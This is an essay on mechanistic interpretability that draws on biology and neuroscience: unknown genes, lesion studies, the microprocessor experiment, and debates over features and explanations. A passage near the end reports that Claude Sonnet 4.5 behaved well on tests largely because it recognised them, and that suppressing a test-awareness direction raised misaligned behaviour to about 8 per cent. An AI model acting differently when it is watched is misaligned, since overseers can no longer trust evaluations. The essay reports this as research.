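*The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* sets a stricter standard. A gene counts as unknown until researchers have direct experimental evidence of its function or can confidently match it to an already characterised protein. An automatic annotation may make a gene worth investigating, but the gene still counts as unknown. Even in *E. coli* K12, one of the most studied bacteria, about 1,600 genes (34 per cent) have no experimental evidence of function. If interpretability researchers applied a similar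 rule, most latents that have only an automatic description would still count as unexplained.

Interpretability researchers could also adapt biologists' methods for proposing what a gene or protein does. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggest reasoning like an engineer about what a cell has to do and which genes might do it. They warn that evolution builds new functions from whatever structures already exist, so the solutions can be clumsy. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* estimates the probability that two proteins share a function, checks that these probabilities are well calibrated, and uses the minimal cell as a test case. Detection and fuzzing scores for a latent's description come with no such guarantee of calibration.

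Two laboratories can sequence a gene of unknown function, delete it or move it to another bacterium, and be sure they are studying the same gene. This is easiest in bacteria, where most genes are unbroken stretches of DNA. A latent, by contrast, belongs to a particular autoencoder, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model may have no similar latent. Researchers trying to work out what an unlabelled latent does may therefore be studying a unit that the model doesn't have.

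Attention heads are a better match for unexplained genes because the architecture fixes which heads exist. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can find head 10.7, so McDougall and colleagues could explain it after another team had left it as a puzzle.

Even for heads, interpretability researchers lack one of biologists' most useful shortcuts, which is inferring function from shared ancestry. An unknown bacterial gene often has relatives in other species whose function is already known. Two networks trained from separate random starting points have no common ancestor, so head 10.7 in one has no special relation to head 10.7 in the other, even if the architectures are identical. Similar heads can still form, but only because training reached the same solution twice, much as birds and insects evolved wings separately. Researchers therefore have to find and test the heads again in each new model,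 unless developers made it and an already studied model by further training the same earlier model.

### Model organisms and test tubes

In his 2011 essay, Rheinberger describes how biologists changed their reasons for studying particular species. Naturalists up to the 19th century were interested in how organisms differ. In the early 20th century, experimenters began to choose organisms that were easy to handle and showed some general process clearly. They then bred and standardised each organism until it was more an instrument than an object of curiosity. Interpretability researchers use small open models such as GPT-2 small and the Pythia family in a similar way, and few people now care how well GPT-2 small writes.

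Model organisms are informative because living things have so much in common. The genetic code is nearly the same in all species, so code words deciphered in extracts of *E. coli* also apply to animals. But not everything carries over. Research on bacteria suggested that a gene is one continuous stretch of DNA, and biologists were surprised to find genes split into separate pieces in organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

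Small networks can mislead researchers in the same way. Induction heads are a good candidate for a general mechanism, but the case for copy suppression is weaker outside GPT-2. Someone who left Gemma-3-27B out of Ma and Rui's comparison would have concluded that language models do not plan rhymes at the line break.

Biochemists simplify further when they reproduce a cell's process in a test tube. The extract keeps only some parts of the process, so biochemists have to check their results against living cells. Lindsey and colleagues likewise test their replacement model's predictions on Claude itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", their graph suggested that Claude first identifies Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents in Claude and activated California latents instead, it answered "Sacramento".

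Researchers can do this check within minutes by running the original model on the same prompt, whereas biochemists may need years to find a way to observe in a living cell what they saw in an extract. Toy models, however, may have no original to check against, because nobody extracted them from a particular language model. To test whether the pentagons in toy models matter elsewhere, researchers would have to derive a prediction about large models and check whether it holds.

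Removing parts can also change how the remaining parts behave. The minimal cell took two to three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the synthetic bacterium it came from, and it grew into irregular filaments. Its designers later made a version with 19 of the deleted genes restored. An isolated circuit has the same problem. When researchers removed the same attention heads from GPT-2 small and from its circuit for choosing a name, the two could behave very differently.

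### Training and evolution

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, thinks her colleagues have taken too little from evolutionary biology. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapts this to AI, replacing evolution with stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. She argues that most researchers ask how a finished model works, while she wants to know why it works that way.

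Saphra's main example comes from image classifiers, which often develop units that respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these units from forming during training, even though the units look essential. Saphra suggests that structures like these may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training.

She also describes two ways to use training as evidence. Researchers can check whether a structure and an ability appear together during training. In one model that learns by filling in missing words, an internal structure formed immediately before the model improved quickly on difficult grammar. Researchers can also train the same network many times from different starting points. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across these runs, they are probably connected.

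The example of the cat units shows that a network can do well without ever developing them, but a network that has them may still depend on them. Similarly, a species could have evolved without a certain organ, yet removing that organ from a living animal might kill it.

Genetics also provides a more general objection to Saphra's argument. Johannsen insisted on treating the genotype (an organism's full set of genes) as "ahistoric", because what an organism inherits depends on the genes in the gametes, not on what happened to its ancestors. With that assumption, geneticists mapped chromosomes without reconstructing how the genes had evolved, and biochemists later deciphered the genetic code without knowing its origin. The case for ignoring history is even stronger for a trained network. Its parameters and input fully determine the probabilities it assigns, so two networks with identical parameters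 behave identically, even if one was trained and the other's parameters were typed in by hand. A complete account of how a network works therefore doesn't need to include its training.

This objection is valid but limited, because some questions about unexplained components are about training. One is whether dropout caused GPT-2 small to develop backup heads. Patching in the finished model could not have tested that, and researchers needed evidence from models trained without dropout to make progress.

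Biologists disagree about what "function" means, and their disagreement helps separate questions about a feature's present effects from questions about its history. The ENCODE project, which set out to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, assigned a biochemical function to 80 per cent of it, but by conservative estimates natural selection is preserving the sequence of only 3 to 8 per cent. Some critics say that a stretch of DNA has a function only if evolution selected it for what it does. Others, especially in medicine, count any causal role as a function. A vestigial unit in a network has no function in the first sense, but it has one in the second if ablating it changes the output. Someone trying to stop a model from producing harmful text needs to know about present effects, while the history is more useful for predicting which structures the next model will develop.

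Outsiders can seldom study that history for the most widely used models. Saphra notes that companies rarely release intermediate versions from training, and that multiple training runs of a large model are available even less often.

### A strange science

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability doesn't fit the usual division of the sciences. It uses the methods of a natural science such as biology to study mathematical functions that people constructed, which would normally belong to a formal science such as algebra. Interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and make observations to understand it, whereas physicists start with observations and look for the mathematics that describes them. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, features are unseen things that researchers have to posit,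 as physicists posited subatomic particles.

The artificial origin of networks is less unusual than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, because synthetic biologists can also build something without understanding it. Hutchison's team had the minimal cell's DNA made chemically and knew its entire sequence, but did not know what almost a third of the genes did. A network differs from a cell in being formal. Its parameters and architecture specify its whole computation, whereas a cell's genome doesn't include the membranes, enzymes and chemical conditions that the cell needs to work.

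Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that the research assumes people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is false, some latents and heads could remain unexplained however carefully researchers study them.

A network is a formal object, so researchers can copy it exactly. Any laboratory can use the same GPT-2 small and reproduce another's experiment to the last digit. Biologists go to great lengths to get genetically uniform animals and still can't make two that are identical. But all copies of GPT-2 small are the same individual, so repeating an experiment on them can't show whether a GPT-2 trained from another starting point would have a similar circuit for choosing a name. Saphra complains that much research ignores this variation between training runs.

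Commercial models also change faster than researchers can study them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it in March 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 workspace study was mainly about a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, Zamecnik's group needed three years just to get its cell-free system working.

Open models last longer, and researchers were still publishing experiments on GPT-2 small in 2026, seven years after its release. How much they can learn about newer models from those experiments depends on universality, for which the evidence is uneven. Descriptions of an autoencoder's latents apply only to the model it was trained on, but the test for induction heads works on any transformer, so researchers can quickly check whether a new model has them.

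## How does the practice compare with neuroscience?

Long before anyone tried similar experiments on artificial networks, neuroscientists were recording from single cells and damaging parts of brains to see what changed. They also learned, often slowly, that some of these experiments prove little. Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of their methods and have far better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains.

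### From single cells to populations

In 1972 Horace Barlow defended a "neuron doctrine", which explains perception through the activity of individual, highly selective cells. By then, researchers had begun to describe cells in the monkey brain that respond to particular objects, and they later studied cells that respond to faces in detail. According to Hu and colleagues, such cells at first seemed to explain how the brain represents objects.

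Neuroscientists then turned to population codes, in which many cells carry information jointly. Suppose a cell in the motor cortex fires 10 + 10 cos *θ* times a second when an animal moves its arm in direction *θ*. A rate of 15 fits both 60 and −60 degrees, so this cell alone can't indicate the direction. A second cell that fires 10 + 10 sin *θ* times a second distinguishes the two, because its rate is about 19 at 60 degrees and about 1 at −60.

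Researchers later asked how the activity of a whole population of neurons develops over time, and how this makes information available to the cells that read it. The broad question of how the brain recognises objects became narrower questions about what the brain represents, how it organises and transforms that information, and how other cells use it.

Selective cells remained important in neuroscience. Electrically stimulating face-selective regions distorts how people see faces, which shows that these regions play some causal part in face perception but not what they compute.

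As in neuroscience, researchers studying image classifiers first found units that respond to particular objects, then learned that they had to test separately whether those units affected the network's behaviour. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. Other researchers found interpretable units that did affect the network's behaviour when changed.

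Hu and colleagues see a general lesson in this parallel. However, people who study artificial networks took many of their methods from neuroscience, so the two histories are not independent. They may have begun with selective units because neuroscientists had. If so, the parallel is weak evidence about whether other fields would go through the same stages.

### Six principles and an invented feature

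Hu and colleagues propose six principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism. To see what they require, suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", whose logit is 4 higher than that of "is". A sparse autoencoder has a latent in layer 3 that is active on plural nouns such as "keys", and a researcher wants to know whether the latent explains the choice of verb.

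Every later inference depends on how researchers measure. For example, the results of activation patching can change with how they alter the input and which metric they use. Here the researcher could check whether setting the latent to zero has the same effect as setting it to its average value.

The unit researchers use in an explanation, such as a cell or a latent, is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the population after excluding the individually selective cells. In the example, ablating the latent might lower the logit difference only from 4 to 3, while removing a direction found by a linear probe lowers it to 0. The researcher should then study the direction instead of the latent.

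A system may represent information without using it. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Suppose the probe detects the plural at "keys" in both layer 3 and layer 9. Replacing the layer 3 activation at "keys" with one from "The key to the cabinet" changes the verb. Doing the same in layer 9 has no effect, perhaps because an attention head has already copied the information to the end of the phrase.

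Even when a component affects the behaviour, researchers still have to find out what it does. At least two accounts fit the layer 3 result:

- The direction carries the content "plural", which a later head copies.
- The direction works as an address that tells the later head which noun to attend to.

Removing the direction should make "are" less likely whether the direction carries content or works as an address. If it works as an address, the head may attend to "cabinet" instead and copy a singular. The researcher can distinguish the two accounts by adding the direction at "key" in "The key to the cabinets". This should favour "are" if the direction carries content, and "is" if it works as an address.

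Even when researchers know what each part does, they still have to work out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li's team on mice that were preparing a movement during a delay. Activity in a region of motor cortex in each hemisphere predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could therefore maintain the preparation and help to restore the other.

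The plural example could involve a similar arrangement. Suppose two heads, A and B, copy the plural to the end of the phrase. Removing either one alone leaves a logit difference of 3.8, but removing both reduces it to 0. The researcher can remove A while holding B's output at its normal value. If the difference falls to 2, B normally supplies about half of the effect and compensates for most of A's share when A is missing. If it stays at 3.8, A normally contributes little.

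Finally, researchers look for what stays the same under other conditions, and use the result to reconsider their starting point. A retrained model might still carry the subject's number to the verb but use different heads to copy it. The explanation should then refer to the shared algorithm rather than to heads A and B. The researcher might next ask whether the same direction also helps the model choose between "it" and "they", which starts the process again.

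Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to cover all six principles or to follow them in a fixed order. The principles help researchers see which claim still lacks evidence, but they don't supply the competing explanations. The plural example was easy because it had two clear alternatives, but researchers would have to think of the alternatives themselves for an unfamiliar latent.

### Silencing part of a songbird's brain

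Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches to illustrate how a real causal effect can mislead. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues studied Nif, a brain region that sends signals to HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the birds' song.

The team temporarily silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded and resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds. But five birds with permanent Nif lesions sang much as before when they resumed singing two days after surgery. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song through practice. Without the lesion experiment, researchers might have concluded from the drug results that Nif helps to produce the song.

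To find out what happened during those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. This worked in four of eleven birds. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. Some early songs were degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally again, and the pattern of HVC activity during song also recovered. Larger lesions had initially disturbed HVC more.

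The researchers concluded that losing input from Nif temporarily disrupts HVC, which can produce the song without Nif once its activity has readjusted. In a computer model of HVC, cells that lost this input often failed to fire, and letting them adjust their firing thresholds restored the sequence. This kind of adjustment could therefore explain the recovery, though other mechanisms might too.

The team found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but permanent lesions left it intact. In one rat, the researchers first silenced the motor cortex and later destroyed it. Ten days after the lesion, the rat performed as well as before.

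Recovery can also mislead. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that when behaviour returns after a permanent lesion, either the region was never directly involved or another region has compensated for its loss. Normal behaviour also doesn't mean that the circuit has returned to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in the HVC of songbirds. After 30 to 90 days of disruption, the birds sang much as before, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

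Hu and colleagues compare the finch experiment to self-repair in language models. In both cases, the rest of the system reacts to the intervention. But silencing Nif made it look more important for song than it was, whereas self-repair makes an ablated head look less important than it is. A closer parallel to the finch experiment is an ablation that puts later layers into an abnormal state and stops them from doing work that doesn't depend on the ablated head.

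Interpretability researchers can't check for this by waiting, since a network with fixed parameters never readjusts. They could train it further after the ablation, but the network might then learn a substitute, which is the kind of relearning that Otchy and colleagues took care to exclude. They can also rerun the same input with chosen later components held at their normal values, which would be hard to do in a bird, and see how much of the damage passed through those components.

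### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily tell whether their methods would find it. Jonas and Kording (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017) tested these methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. Other researchers had photographed the chip, reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 main transistors and built a simulation that could run video games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as behaviours of an organism.

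A satisfactory explanation would cover how the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers (small internal stores). It would also cover how the adder is built from logic gates, and the gates from transistors.

Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. It affected two games for about 200 others and only one game for 186. A researcher could have called some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

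The label would be wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. A transistor might seem specific to *Donkey Kong* if, for example, only that game used a certain instruction before its first frame. The damage had a real effect, but the effect depended on the three games the researchers happened to test.

The other analyses also found patterns without explaining the processor:

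| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including ones that store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Transistors with strong preferences for certain levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
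| Comparing the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | What the coordinated activity computes |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real connections, such as from the decoder to the status bits | In *Pitfall*, the effect of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers |
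| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor carries out instructions |

Unlike the dead salmon, the chip was processing information, and many of the patterns were real, but they did not explain how the chip works.

Jonas and Kording concede that large mammalian brains have much more specialised parts than a processor, so linking a region to a behaviour may be more informative in those brains. But the chip should have been easier to understand, because it has fewer kinds of parts and behaves the same way every time. The study also used each method fairly naively. Neuroscientists who adapted their experiments as they learned about the chip might have done better.

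Jonas and Kording suggest improvements to their own experiments. They could have controlled which instructions the processor was executing, so that each experiment isolated one operation. They could also have searched for an adder, if theory had given them reason to expect one, and compared several processors.

Interpretability researchers already do much of this. Wang's team used prompts that isolate how a model chooses a name, and Zhong's team compared many networks trained on modular addition. Nanda's team used trigonometric formulas to identify the algorithm in one such network, much as an engineer who knew about adders could have looked for one in the chip. These studies are better examples of how to explain a component than a list of everything that changes when researchers remove it.

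### Why complete access is not enough

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in the chip and change any of them. They chose the chip partly to test the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. Full access to a system much simpler than the brain did not lead to an explanation, so they concluded that more data alone would not explain the brain.

A complete record of a system may not explain it, because the record can be at the wrong level of description. A list of every transistor's state at every moment contains all the information about an addition, but it doesn't identify which transistors form the adder. Someone has to find the groups of transistors that work together and describe what each group does. Researchers have to do the same with a language model's parameters and activations.

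Another reason is that researchers can't run every experiment, even when they can run any one they choose. A researcher could ablate each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or each of the 10,296 pairs, but not all 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads (about 2 × 10⁴³). Choosing which sets to test requires some idea of how the heads might work together.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) draw a similar lesson from attempts to map all the connections in a brain. Supporters hoped such maps would lead to explanations of mental abilities, but the results disappointed many. Parts of the brain rarely match single steps in a mental process, and even researchers who claim to start without a theory must decide what to record and which behaviours to study.

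Vilas and colleagues think many interpretability studies stop too early, after locating a component that matters but before identifying the operation it performs. In one of their examples from neuroscience, researchers had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood those circuits better only after proposing the steps that the computation might require.

Some interpretability researchers are more optimistic about access to the systems they study. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. The first is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like. Its author thinks researchers should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", because neuroscientists have found the brain so hard to understand.

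Jonas and Kording barely used their access to the microprocessor to test competing explanations, so their study doesn't refute this. Access is most valuable once researchers have explanations to compare. Otchy and colleagues had to implant electrodes in living birds and could use only four of their eleven lesions. An interpretability researcher testing whether the plural direction carries content or works as an address can run both versions of the experiment on thousands of sentences, starting each time from exactly the same network.

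### Concepts borrowed from neuroscience

If data are not the main obstacle, the concepts may be. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability takes almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older approach that models the mind with networks of simple units. The concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread across many neurons, and that representations can overlap. Among the methods, looking for the texts that most activate a latent resembles David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments to find the images that excite a cell in the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists were using in the 1990s.

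Sharkey calls this inheritance "unfortunate" because computational neuroscience has not made much progress, which he attributes to the difficulty of studying brains. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* goes further and reads him as saying that researchers imported these concepts without examining whether they suit artificial networks. Sharkey doesn't say this outright in his post, although he does question some of the assumptions that came with the concepts.

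The stronger version is too harsh as a description of the whole field. Elhage and colleagues built toy models to find out when networks store overlapping features, and others have tested sparse autoencoders on random networks and artificial data. But much of this checking came after the concepts were in use. For example, the idea of a selective neuron suits a brain, where each cell is a physical object, better than it suits a transformer's residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary.

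Interpretability researchers also lost time by borrowing too little from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had observed mixed selectivity, in which a cell responds to a mixture of properties, perhaps as early as 1998. Sharkey points out that about two decades later, researchers studying artificial networks still treated polysemantic units as an unexpected obstacle.

The researcher Adam Shai replied to Sharkey that neuroscience is limited both by the difficulty of experimenting on brains and by the lack of the right framework for explaining how an intelligent system computes. He offers language models as weak evidence, because the approach inherited from neuroscience has made limited progress on them even though they are easy to experiment on. He also doubts that Sharkey's proposed alternative, which divides a network's parameters rather than its activations into components, differs much from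 what researchers already do.

Sharkey agrees that the field may not have the right framework, but thinks current ideas are probably closer to it than Shai does. He says slow progress in neuroscience is no reason to prefer ideas far from existing ones. Limited progress on language models can't settle the disagreement either, because an unsuitable framework or a difficult problem would produce it. The microprocessor is a clearer case because engineers already had a good framework for explaining it, and standard neuroscience methods did not lead to that framework.

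## Must features be defined before they can be explained?

Interpretability researchers have worked out what some attention heads do without agreeing on what a feature is. Some consider this disagreement normal for a young science, while others warn that vague claims have already led researchers to false conclusions. Several have proposed formal criteria for explanations, and a team at Google DeepMind would rather judge the work by whether it helps with practical problems.

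### Observing before defining

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that a young science often has to look at things before it can measure them. Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century. Biologists had to recognise cells before they could count them, as doctors now count white blood cells in cancer research.

Their other example is spectral lines, the narrow bands of colour in the light from a hot gas. They hold that these lines became quantitative only when Niels Bohr connected them with the orbits of electrons. In fact Johann Balmer had published a formula for the visible lines of hydrogen in 1885, almost thirty years before Bohr's theory:

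wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4)

For *n* = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Balmer could calculate the lines' wavelengths accurately although nobody knew what produced them. The example shows that physicists didn't need to define what they were studying first, but it doesn't show that numbers have to come late in an investigation.

Olah and Jermyn also argue more generally that an experiment to decide between two hypotheses is useful only if one of them is roughly right, and researchers in a new field may not have thought of the right one. A 19th-century physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions. A single number can help someone choose between known possibilities but rarely suggests a new one. For example, the four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same mean, standard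 deviation and correlation, but look very different when plotted.

Olah and Jermyn report making this mistake themselves. They tried a different sparsity penalty for autoencoders, and the summary statistics looked promising. They realised the statistics were misleading only when they inspected individual latents.

Some interpretability researchers decide whether to trust something they have only seen by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. For example, a flawed lens can distort an image, but it couldn't have produced the cells Hooke saw through his microscope. This kind of evidence holds even if the researcher picked the best example, because the cells would be real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

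The structure in a network's latents may come from something other than what the network learned. Heap and colleagues found structured latents in random networks, but the structure came from the input text. Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers must rule out every other source of a pattern and can easily fool themselves. Comparing trained networks with random ones exposed this problem, which looking at more latents would not have done.

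### Errors that vague claims can hide

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers rely too much on intuition. Saliency maps are one of their two main examples. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's decision, typically by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, a viewer may conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

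In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of neural networks with random numbers, and many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using the network. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the network. In one study, seeing saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in a later study of image classification, it helped only a little.

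Intuition is especially unreliable in spaces with many dimensions. Most numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one, lie near zero. But a point whose coordinates are *d* such numbers is usually about √*d* from the centre. With 1,000 dimensions that distance is about 32, and nearly every point lies between 29 and 34 from the centre, so almost none are near it. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár to show why this matters. If a unit responds to images of random noise, a method that generates its "optimal" image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit most.

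Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state in advance which result would count against their claim, and to compare every striking example with a suitable baseline. They would keep intuition, which they regard as the source of good hypotheses. They don't ask for a general definition of "feature".

Olah and Jermyn could reply that careful measurement does not protect a researcher who is measuring the wrong thing. They compare some interpretability papers to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, because these papers measure a quantity very rigorously without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. Each of the two cases supports a different side. A numerical comparison showed that saliency maps had misled people who looked at pictures, while looking at latents showed that the new sparsity penalty had misled people who relied on statistics.

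Some errors come from concepts rather than measurements, and Williams and colleagues describe one that philosophers helped with. Early studies of introspection in language models checked only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. But a model can also infer accurate statements about itself from what it has learned about similar systems. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long proposed ways to control for this. He and a group of interpretability researchers then tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, could.

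Jack Lindsey of Anthropic drew on this research in 2025 when he inserted concepts into a model's activations and tested whether the model noticed. Lederman and Mahowald later distinguished noticing that something has changed from knowing what was inserted, and argued that Lindsey's results established only the first ability. Each distinction in this history led to a better experiment or a more careful conclusion, but researchers made it after they had already run experiments with a cruder concept.

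Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has a single correct set of parts. A large autoencoder often has several latents where a smaller one has just one, but this is a failure only if there should be one true list of features. Biologists likewise study the same body as organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. One could object that this makes a bad autoencoder too easy to excuse, because someone can always claim that its latents suit another purpose. Williams and colleagues partly answer this by judging each set of parts by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. An autoencoder can still fail by that standard if the researcher names the purpose before seeing the results.

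### Formal criteria for an explanation

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, requires the researcher to write the explanation as an algorithm and specify which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm must then have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it does so in two steps:

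s = a + b

y = s + c

The researcher also proposes that a particular direction in the activations holds *s*. To test this, she runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copies the activation along that direction from the second run into the first. If the direction holds *s*, this changes *s* from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds only *a*, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it holds the final total, the output should be 15. A single test can distinguish these three explanations, but she would need many more pairs of inputs to trust the result.

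Causal abstraction is precise, but it tests an algorithm without suggesting one. McDougall and colleagues could not have written down the steps of copy suppression before they studied the head. The result also depends on which mappings between algorithm and network the researcher allows, because a wrong explanation can pass the test if the mapping is flexible enough.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out what kind of explanation the field should be looking for. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

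- It is model-level. It explains the probabilities that the network itself assigns to the next token, not the behaviour of a product that adds search tools or repeated sampling.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really in the network. A convenient fiction that helps people predict the output does not qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic. It goes step by step from the input to the output and leaves no gaps, so a correlation or a statement of purpose is not enough.
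- It is falsifiable.

An early guess was that GPT-2's negative heads help the model hedge. This describes a purpose, so by itself it does not meet the causal-mechanistic condition. The copy suppression account comes much closer because it describes what a head does at each step.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. A network that does modular addition by the Pizza method can give the same answers as one that uses the Clock. If the two methods really differ, the Clock is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the Pizza network but not an explanatorily faithful one.

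Some interpretability researchers adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation pattern represents a property, such as a noun being plural, only if it carries information about that property, the model uses this information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. For example, copying the pattern for a plural noun into a sentence with a singular noun should make the model more likely to treat the noun as plural. A researcher can test all three conditions without settling what "feature" means in general.

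A strict reading of the ban on gaps would exclude most published explanations. The circuit for choosing a name leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, and attribution graphs contain error nodes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for some of these gaps because they hold that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs more detail than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Because the standard then varies with the purpose, the formal definition alone doesn't determine whether a particular explanation is good enough.

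The best argument for defining terms early is that researchers can't avoid making assumptions about features. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Researchers who keep only the largest latents also assume that weakly active features seldom matter. A researcher who declines to define "feature" has therefore still built a partial definition into the autoencoder, and is less likely to question it if nobody has written it down.

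### Judging by usefulness

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They expected a classifier that used a few interpretable latents to handle unfamiliar prompts better than a linear probe trained on the raw activations. The classifier did worse, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from a separate study, in which classifiers built on latents did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

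In the subsequent discussion, Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test what many people thought it did. Even if an autoencoder divided the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, he would not necessarily expect a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts to generalise better. Another participant suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the dataset. A latent that accurately represented the model's concept could then perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though researchers would learn more about the model from the latent.

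A member of the team replied that the decision had not rested on this experiment alone. Autoencoders had also done poorly on other practical tasks, and problems such as absorption were becoming clear. He added that good uses for autoencoders should not be so hard to find if they were as good as people had hoped.

Google DeepMind's team later turned this attitude into a research programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. The team regrets having spent much of 2024 comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity. Nobody knew how small the error would have to be, or what a smaller but still substantial error meant.

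Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not provide a better one. They did not need to understand in detail how the model recognises tests.

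But they need to know something about the direction to interpret the 8 per cent. The model may behave badly in 8 per cent of cases when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Or subtracting the direction may have disturbed other processing and caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such side effects are hard to rule out. Researchers could check for them by subtracting unrelated directions of the same length and seeing whether the rate rises as much. A direction can therefore be useful before anyone has explained it, but users may have to explain it at least partly to know what they have achieved.

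Some useful directions might never be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a model relies on but people could not understand even with help. An engineer could still find a direction for such a concept by trial and error and use it to control the model. But without an explanation, the engineer would have little basis for predicting when the control would fail.

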